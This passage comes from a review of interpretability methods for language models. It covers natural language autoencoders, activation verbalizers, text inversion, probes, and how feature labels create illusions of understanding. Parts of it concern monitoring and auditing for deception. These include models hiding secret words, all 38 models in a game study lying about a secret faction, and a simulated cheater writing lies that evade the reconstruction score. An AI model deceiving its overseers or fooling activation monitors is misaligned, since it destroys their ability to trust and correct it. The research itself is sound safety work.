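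There are two replies to the claim that reconstruction reveals nothing about truth. One is that edited descriptions can change what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model usually chose. They edited the description so that it mentioned a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, they changed the model's activation at the line break to

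*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where *α* sets the strength of the push. At a sufficient strength the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit had put the word "mouse" into the text, so the push might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment was less open to this objection. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions implied a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This push worked better than one in a random direction. However, the behaviour is fragile and didn't seem to recur in the public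 version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results are evidence, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The researchers learned that the activation matters to the rhyme by changing the activation and reading the output. In the number experiment, the changed state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the result is consistent with all three.

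The other reply is based on deleting claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. If truth helps reconstruction, training should favour true claims. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same ordering would appear if only closeness to the text mattered, because true claims are usually closest to it and related falsehoods come next. The deleted claims were also all about the text, not the model's own processing. The trends were noisy, and any pressure towards truth was too weak to lower the rate of false claims.

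If wording closer to the truth tends to produce better reconstructions, a description with a high score is likely to have roughly the right subject. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details. But a high score does not help an auditor who has to distinguish "the model suspects a test" from "the prompt looks artificial".

Šekrst and Geld suggest making the editing method a routine check. An evaluator would change one characterizing clause and compare the two reconstructions. If they are practically the same, the score does not support the clause, and the evaluator marks it as unverified. If they differ, the evaluator can steer the model along the difference between them and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. They also suggest printing identifying and characterizing clauses separately, so that readers can see which parts the score supports.

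### Changing the reward

Another response is to change what the verbalizer gets rewarded for. Lek and colleagues begin with a different flaw in the loss, which is that it can fail to reward useful information. Even the best possible reconstructor has to give a single answer for each description, although the description may fit many activations. If *μ* is the average of those activations, the smallest expected error is

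2 − 2‖*μ*‖

Suppose there are four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so the smallest expected error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is also zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and training does not reward the verbalizer for supplying this information.

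Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor estimates the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction as right. Flow-NLA rewards a description according to how much it helps the reconstructor across many levels of noise. The table compares the resulting NLAs with ones the same researchers trained in the standard way.

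| Target model | Assertion risk, standard | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as informative as before. On classification tasks, the two methods differed by less than a point, although Flow-NLA was somewhat worse at predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

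Most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents false claims from increasing during training and does little to remove those already present after the warm start. The theory doesn't explain why false claims became rarer. It concerns information that the old reward ignored, and the new reward can still favour false wording that helps to recover the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that differences in how they ran the models may account for part of the gap.

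### Changing the model

Dingeto proposes to train the target model so that its activations contain certain facts in a form that is easy to read. The method, decodability supervision, adds simple classifiers to the model during training. Each has to read chosen content from the model's activations, such as whether a given word occurred in the recent text. The model then minimises

loss = prediction error + *w* × error of the added classifiers

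where *w* sets how much the classifiers count. The answers come from the text itself, so the model and its classifiers have no opportunity to agree on a code. An auditor can later train a new probe to check any claim about the chosen content.

In the artificial stories and scenes, this nearly solved the problem. New verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Pythia 160M, which learned from real text, gave more modest results:

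| Test on Pythia 160M | With decodability supervision | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Words a description attributes to the text that are really in it | 44% | 6% |
| Chance that a probe ranks a true claim above a false one | 96% | 82% |
| The same, after someone edits in a lie that keeps the reconstruction score high | 95% | 51% |

The last row is relevant to safety. The simulated cheater chose the false words that damaged the reconstruction least, which removed about 87% of the usual reconstruction penalty for a lie. The probe still detected the lies because it reads the activation, not the edited text.

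For 64 chosen words, the increase in prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 it was substantial. Supervision helps only with the content the developers chose, and gave no advantage on other words. Developers also have to include it in training and continue it, because its effect fades within a few hundred training steps without it. The model may not use the facts that are present, since replacing the activations barely changed Pythia's behaviour. A developer could therefore verify that a description is right about the words in a text, but would find it much harder to choose the right answers for a classifier of hidden intentions. The verbalizer was still wrong about more than half of the words it mentioned, so the probe is a better source than the verbalizer's descriptions.

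### Use in late 2026

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and in May its researchers planned to include NLA checks for evaluation awareness in future audits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning reveals less. Another reason is the growing number of investigations into misbehaviour, which often depend on what a model was processing when it acted.

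Lindsey writes that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. NLAs inspect activations, but in May Anthropic described them as impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

How much checking a description needs depends on how it is used. Šekrst and Geld think a published error rate may be enough when a description only suggests where to look next. They would require a claim about a model's purposes to pass a test by intervention before it goes into an audit report. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text alongside the claim, as a minimum estimate of how often claims about the model's processing are wrong.

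## Whether a description reports the model's state or only its input

An auditor can usually read a model's input, so a description of an activation is useful only if it adds information beyond that input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by outside means such as prompting.

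Denamganaï gives an exact version for an outsider who has only the transcript. Let *π* be one run of a model, including its weights, its input and everything it computes, and let *X*(*π*) be the part a monitor sees. Then

settled(*x*) = the statements true of every run *π*′ for which *X*(*π*′) = *x*

A statement is privileged if a monitor can check it from the activation but not from the transcript. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to keep the word "moon" secret and another to keep "ship" secret, and a user asks both for a hint. "The user wants a hint" is true of both runs, and a monitor can check it from the transcript. "The model is hiding the word 'moon'" is true of only one run, so a monitor can check it only by seeing something that differs between the two, such as an activation. A monitor that reads only activations may be less accurate about the input than a person with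 the transcript, because an activation may not encode every detail of the text.

### How a restated prompt can look like insight

Suppose a model backtracks on a step in a proof, and a verbalizer reports that the model "is uncertain about modular arithmetic". If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic, the verbalizer may have recovered those words from the activation and added the doubt itself. The example comes from a forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. The paper on the same work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls the problem text inversion. Activation oracles are prone to it because they are trained mostly to predict the tokens near an activation.

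Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion could also explain good benchmark scores. They examined two methods that insert a target model's activations into a verbalizer:

- Patchscopes needs no training. It puts the activation of one token into a prompt such as "The official currency of x", in place of "x". It tries this at every layer of the verbalizer and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer.
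- Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of all the tokens at once.

The benchmark has six tasks, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. A good score on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a method conveys privileged information. LIT may still convey some, and with Llama it beat the baseline on the two tasks about athletes.

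They also checked that the activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work. A copy of Llama trained to rebuild the text from all the activations reproduced it almost word for word. A smaller model, given only one activation, rebuilt "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". When an ordinary Llama answered the benchmark's questions from the text rebuilt from all the activations, it again averaged 0.64. LIT could therefore get its score by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge.

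### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on 500 short texts about each person. Then they gave the target only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person. The table gives LIT's results for the person's country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer.

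| What the target had learned | Example | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 72% | 36% |
| The same facts, shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and facts | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0% | 0% |

In the shuffled case, LIT's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time. It still gave the country that the name suggests, although the target model had learned a different one.

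The target could state the invented people's countries with 86% accuracy when prompted directly, but that shows only that the facts were in its weights. They may not have been in the activations LIT read, which came from the first half of the network. The target also started from a pretrained Llama that presumably associates "Mohammad Aziz" with Pakistan. Its activations may still have represented that association, in which case LIT's answer was partly right.

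A reversed experiment avoids both problems. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on invented people, so a verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When both models were trained on the invented world, the averages were 24% and 35%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference, though the two tests may have used different people. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the verbalizer must have supplied those values, because they were not in the target's training.

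The answer can also come from the auditor's question. When LIT read activations from a text about a New Zealand coin, and the auditor insisted in the question that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was the shekel. NLAs avoid this problem because they always use the same prompt.

These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and methods that predate NLAs. Later researchers have tried to design tests that a verbalizer can't pass by restating the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, evaluates its oracles on information absent from the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

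### Maths without written reasoning

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, the intermediate steps appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In 2026, researchers looked for such steps with the released NLAs for Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used about 900 competition problems for school pupils and told each model to answer immediately. Each model's NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

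Of the 123 easiest problems, Gemma got 45 right. The descriptions included its answer in 84% of these cases, but singled it out from the other numbers listed in only 42%. For a question about the diagonals of an octagon, the description gave the correct formula and answer, 20, but also listed 24 and 28 as possible answers. A verbalizer that lists enough plausible numbers will often include the right one, so the 42% is the better measure of what a reader could learn. When Gemma was wrong, the descriptions included its answer 47% of the time and never singled it out. Only 16% of the descriptions for correct answers contained anything like a coherent chain of reasoning.

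The researchers also compared each NLA's reconstructions with a fixed guess, the mean activation over the problems. For Qwen, the mean was closer to the true activations than the reconstructions were, which makes the FVE negative. These activations all came from the same place in similar prompts, so they varied much less than activations from ordinary text. If their average squared distance from the mean is 0.10 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, then

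FVE = 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = −0.5

even if the same error would give a high FVE on varied text. When the prompts differed only in the price of a can of soup, the mean beat all three NLAs. A good FVE on ordinary text therefore can't show that a description captures details as small as a number in a problem. The descriptions may still contain some of these details, and Gemma's NLA did track the changes in price to some extent.

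In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement and a few examples of the NLA's style, without access to the activation. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten did as well. The real description's reconstruction score therefore doesn't prove that it contains anything beyond what a good guesser could infer from the problem, though it could. Choosing the best of ten also uses the true activation, but this adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

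The most impressive description came when Gemma was asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed this idea from the description and used the edit to steer Gemma, it answered 6.

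But Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. The steering result was also weaker than it looked, because edits of this kind corrected 11 of 65 promising cases, while edits borrowed from a different problem corrected 10. Almost any edit could apparently correct some wrong answers, so a correction didn't confirm the explanation.

NLAs may still be able to reveal hidden reasoning. These models may not have done much of it, particularly on problems they got wrong, and they may not have settled on an answer by the layer the NLA read, about two thirds of the way through the network.

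### What a model knows but can't report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found better evidence that descriptions can add something. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on the age group of a blogger, the period a book dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Then they asked Qwen each question in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of activations from four to eight points in the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

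Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. Representing a writer's native language helps a language model predict the next word, but developers are unlikely to have trained the assistant to state it. Qwen read the descriptions in both conditions, so the gain can't come from a more capable reader.

The gain could instead come from the verbalizer's training. The verbalizer is a copy of Qwen that was first trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It may have recovered the text from the activations and become better than the original Qwen at inferring things from it. Qwen also received eight descriptions for each point, or 32 to 64 per text, so it could rely on whatever most of them suggested. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of description from the text alone would show how much of the gain depends on the activations.

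The advantage also depends on how weak the model is. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so the clues must be in the text. Qwen's knowledge of them is latent only because Qwen can't report it. That knowledge isn't privileged in Denamganaï's sense to the extent that a better reader can work it out from the transcript. For a model as capable as Opus, an evaluator would need to find other facts that the model represents but can't state.

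Longer training didn't always help. All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the scores for a book's period and for describing how Qwen solved a maths problem fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The scores for secret words and for concepts the researchers had injected into the activations kept rising for most of the training. The scores for a blogger's age and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed about the same.

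The scores may be falling because restating the input helps earn the reward. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read 12 consecutive activations reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. Training may replace information useful to an auditor with quotations that help the reconstructor more.

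Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward accurate ones. Fifty extra rounds of training with this reward made the claims about the text substantially more accurate. The descriptions became worse at reporting injected concepts, but the other scores did not decline meaningfully. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two universities, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned only an "academic event" at a "likely university setting".

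The judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, so the reward makes a description more reliable about the input but not about what the model is doing with it.

### Telling the three sources apart

A claim in a description can come from the input, from the verbalizer's own knowledge or from the target's state. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on questions that the two models would answer differently. If the input suggests a third answer, the verbalizer's choice shows where it came from. With invented people and countries, the experiment could go like this:

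1. Teach the target that Gravos comes from Veloria.
2. Teach the verbalizer that Gravos comes from Lumina. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the researcher has to do this after making the copy.
3. Give the target the prompt "A newspaper says that Gravos comes from Norland. In fact, Gravos comes from", and check that it continues with "Veloria".
4. Train a probe to check that "Veloria" can be read from the activation. Otherwise, a verbalizer that never mentions it may have had nothing to find.
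5. Have the verbalizer describe the activation, and record which country it names.
6. Repeat this with many people, swapping the countries around so that no name is easier to guess.

| Country named | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Norland | The input |
| Lumina | The verbalizer's own knowledge |
| Veloria | The target's state |
| A fourth country, assigned to nobody | A guess |

The contribution of the target's state is then

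share naming the target's country − share naming the unassigned country

"Norland" would correctly report something in the activation, since the target model has processed the word, but an auditor could get it by reading the prompt.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) held two of the three sources constant. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and used the released NLAs unchanged. The three copies received the same prompts, none of which contained the words. On these prompts, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same, the difference must have come from the target.

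This is much better than LIT's 3% on the shuffled countries. The NLAs read a later layer, by which point the target model may have retrieved more of its stored information. A secret word is also an easy case because the model's whole task is to hint at it, whereas "My name is Mohammad Aziz" includes no request for a country.

Researchers can also subtract the input. If a fine-tuned model and the original read the same text *x*, the difference

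Δ = *h*(fine-tuned, *x*) − *h*(original, *x*)

removes much of what the two activations share, including most of the information about the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA to describe such differences and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. On a harder task, detecting whether fine-tuning had made a model broadly misaligned, the method beat a baseline without access to internals but not the best existing ways of comparing two models.

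These controls are harder to run on a suspicion or an intention, because a researcher can't teach it to the model as a fact about an invented person. Denamganaï proposes steering the model towards a persona while leaving the transcript unchanged. A monitor that reads only the transcript can then do no better than chance, so any verbalizer that does better must be using the activation. The researcher would have to confirm the change independently, for instance by judging what the steered model writes next, and check that steering hasn't produced activations unlike any the verbalizer saw in training. Putting the persona in the instructions and hiding them from the monitor would be more natural, but the state would then come from the input. Models that learned to misbehave through fine-tuning are closer to the case an auditor worries about, though the researcher still has to verify what they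 learned.

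## Why a description can feel like understanding

A reader who learns that a unit stands for deception may feel that they understand it, whether or not they could say when it will next be active. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, define an illusion of understanding as a false belief about one's own understanding. One way to measure it is

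overconfidence = average confidence − share of predictions that are correct

Suppose someone reads a unit's label and predicts whether the unit is active on each of 100 new texts, feeling 90% sure each time. If 60 predictions are right, the reader is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Another reader who gets 60 right but feels only 60% sure makes just as many mistakes but has no illusion of understanding.

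A true label can create an illusion of understanding if the reader thinks it covers more than it does. This differs from plain error, which is a false belief about the unit that a better label can correct. The illusion also doesn't require deception by the model. The reader may come away too confident even if the explainer does its job well and the model under study has no influence on the label.

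### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known experiments on this are by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who published them in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their basic procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
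3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of something higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the effect in experts as well as novices.

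Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after explaining an unrelated phenomenon. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest, so the drop may not come entirely from finding gaps in their knowledge of the item they rated.

One proposed cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio works. People can then mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how its parts do it. A label makes this substitution easy because it describes what a unit responds to but not how the network computes it.

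Messeri and Crockett apply this psychology to scientists who use AI tools. They cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad, reductive and quantitative, and note that feeling one understands doesn't always match actual understanding. In another experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, without having learned anything else about it. A machine-written label with a score beside it has most of these appealing qualities, and it also suggests that someone else already understands the unit.

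They describe two further illusions that could affect interpretability. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit their tools. Someone who browses labels, for instance, will mostly consider hypotheses that an explainer can put into a phrase. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists treat a tool as neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. The article is a perspective on science in general and reports no experiment on labels, so applying it to labels is an extrapolation.

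### How labels encourage overconfidence

A reader who doubts a label will usually check it against the examples shown beside it. The explainer often wrote the label from those same examples, so they are likely to fit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier user studies, in which raters judged how well a description matched the inputs that activated the unit most. This can measure only recall, and only for the strongest activations. The raters could not have noticed that a unit labelled "days of the week" is inactive on many days, because they were shown no such case. A visible pattern is also weak evidence, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see patterns just as often in the top examples for random directions.

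Familiar words also imply properties that nobody has tested. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programmers who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using G0034 instead, to see whether anyone could still be convinced. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same idea, repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only a link between HAPPINESS and G1073, which is much less impressive.

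Interpretability researchers can easily run McDermott's test, because every unit already has a number. If an argument about a model is convincing when it mentions "the deception feature" but not when it mentions feature 6442, it persuades because of the word "deception" rather than the evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds a related tension in Anthropic's work, which acknowledges a sharp distinction between features and human concepts but relies on them matching when it uses features to explain a model.

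Readers don't necessarily notice when an explanation lacks the information they want. In a user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants mostly read explanations of an AI's decisions correctly when the answer was in them. When it wasn't, they rarely realized it was missing and filled the gap with their own assumptions. For example, four participants saw that a feature's current value had counted against an applicant and took this as evidence of which way to change it, although the explanation didn't show what a change would do. People make much the same mistake when they infer a unit's effect from the inputs that activate it.

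Fluent wording may add to the problem. The description "days of the week" reads the same whether its precision is 0.95 or 0.5, and readers can't tell from a grammatical sentence how few examples the explainer was given.

### A unit labelled "deception"

The label "deception" suggests that the model is deceiving someone. But an explainer may have chosen it because the unit is active on stories about betrayal, which the model could process without deceiving anyone. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how useful such labels are when a model does lie. They gave models a made-up transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one faction, and had the other players ask which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

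In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. The only reliably active feature had a label about secrecy. The researchers then used a steering tool on more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying even when they turned these features down as far as the tool allowed. The tool did work on some topics, since steering a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

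| What "deception" suggests | What activating texts alone can support | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deceiving someone | The text is about deception | Most of the features were inactive during lies |
| Suppressing the unit makes the model honest | Nothing | The model still lied |
| The model represents its own statement as false | Nothing | No test |
| The model intends to create a false belief | Nothing | No test |

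The last two rows would need a different experiment, because DeLeeuw and colleagues define deception by what a model does and assume nothing about its beliefs. They call their findings preliminary, and some models had as few as two trials.

The same paper shows how easy it is to read too much into labels. In a separate test with 149 prompts about insider trading, feature activations differed depending on whether the model made the trade or refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these features capture ethical decision-making, but the labels describe only the subject and format of the text.

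Other labels related to deception have held up better. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) examined ten such features and found that two, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had by far the most connections to the others. The researchers predicted that steering this pair would have a strong effect, and tested it against all 28 pairs of the remaining features. Suppressing the pair changed the model's behaviour in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the other pairs. Amplifying it did so in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%. Both labels are about secrecy, like the one feature that was reliably active in the game, so "secrecy" may describe these features better than "deception". But the two studies used different kinds of features, and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

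### What people can predict from an explanation

The largest experiment on how well people understand units used images instead of text. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine image networks. Each trial showed nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

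When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time in the easiest version of the task, where the test photographs were also among the most extreme for the unit. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, even though these still activated the unit more strongly than almost all others. With synthetic examples, which an algorithm had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, accuracy dropped almost to chance. People had evidently learned what the extremes looked like but much less about how the unit ordinarily behaves.

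Participants also rated their confidence on a three-point scale. With photographs as examples, confident answers were more often right for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

There is less evidence about text labels. In a small test in *SAEExplainer*, three people read a feature's label and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. On average, they were right for 31 of 50 features with Neuronpedia's default labels and 43.67 with labels from the trained explainer. Guessing would give 25. The default labels therefore helped only a little, but a good label can help a lot. The researchers did not report how confident the three people were.

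No published study seems to have measured both confidence and accuracy when people use text labels to predict a unit's activity. The closest evidence concerns a model's explanations of its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and had them predict its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

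| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The improvement is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we assume that 1 on the scale means 50% sure and 5 means certain, average confidence rises from about 78% to 92%, and overconfidence from about 16 points to 29. The exact figures depend on that assumption, but confidence clearly rose much more than accuracy did.

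Sometimes an explanation made a prediction worse. Hong and Roth describe people who abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. An important weakness of the study is that the explanation always came in the second phase, so people may have become more confident partly because they had already thought about the task.

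Confidence can be a sign of accuracy, depending on the kind of explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an AI agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. More confident answers were more accurate with a method called DSE but less accurate with one called OAD. When people rated their overall confidence with each method, accuracy was about 20 points higher for DSE than for OAD at every confidence level, so asking users whether an explanation helped them would not have revealed the difference.

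### Dead salmon and the need for a null hypothesis

Researchers can mislead themselves with statistics as well as with words. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner had measured many locations, and the analysis did not correct for those that would pass the test by chance.

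*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In one test, researchers ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and found internal quantities that seemed to track whether a review was positive. If someone tests 1,000 meaningless units for a link with lying and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. An explainer could then write a plausible label for each.

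A finding therefore needs a null hypothesis, a specific account of what the method would return if the claimed structure weren't there. Randomised networks, which Heap and colleagues used to test label scores, provide one. A researcher can run the same analysis on *B* randomised versions, count the number *k* that score at least as well as the real network, and calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

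If none of 20 randomised versions scores as well, *p* is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. Some controls take even less computation, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activation vectors at one layer.

A finding can pass such a test and still have the wrong label. Suppose a unit is active on twenty stories about betrayal and no randomised network has anything similar. The pattern is then probably real, but "deception", "disloyalty" and "conflict between friends" may all fit it equally well. The paper calls this non-identifiability and considers it the deeper problem, because better estimates of uncertainty don't resolve it. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until a researcher finds evidence that separates them. Here, that evidence could be how the unit responds to a story about a lie told to a stranger, or about a quarrel in which everyone is honest.

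### Whether labels do more harm than good

The case against labels can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. Most readers use labels without testing them.
2. The words in a label usually imply more than anyone has tested.
3. Reading a label raises confidence more than it raises the ability to predict the unit.
4. People who feel that they understand a unit are less likely to investigate it.
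5. The resulting mistakes cost more than labels save in time and add in discoveries.

So labels do more harm than good, and researchers should use catalogue numbers and examples instead.

The first premise is plausible, because people usually explore a large set of features through its labels, but nobody seems to have measured the habits it describes. The second has good support, at least for words like "deception". The third extrapolates from GPT-4's explanations of its own answers to labels of units. The fourth is much weaker, because Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overrate their understanding but didn't show that they then stop looking. Nobody has measured the harms and benefits in the fifth, and removing labels would create a serious problem, because no one can search a million numbered features for those worth studying.

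Defenders of labels can reply that a label is a hypothesis, useful for the tests it prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes mechanistic interpretability as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and testing those predictions by intervening on the model. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who treat them as provisional are less likely to be misled. He recommends preregistration, or writing down a prediction before seeing the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because that work is meant to generate hypotheses.

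Labels have sometimes worked this way. The prediction about the two secrecy features began with their labels and connections, and the descriptions that mentioned Russian too early led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. Testing can also improve the labels. *SAGE* (2025) checks them by writing new texts that should activate the feature and by predicting its activity on texts the explainer hasn't seen. *SAEExplainer* trains an explainer on the results of similar tests, and that explainer correctly described the "Hates" feature, which an earlier label had got wrong.

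Even this kind of testing can make a label worse in some respects. When the explainer in *SAEExplainer* chose from more candidate labels, the winning labels were better at activating features but worse at describing the features' effects on the model's output.

The reply is a sound objection to banning labels, but it describes how people should use them. An untested label looks the same on the page as a thoroughly tested one unless the publisher adds a record of the tests, so a reader who sees only the word "deception" has no reason to treat it as provisional. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by giving some investigators labels and others only numbers and examples, then counting each group's true findings and false beliefs.

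## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs

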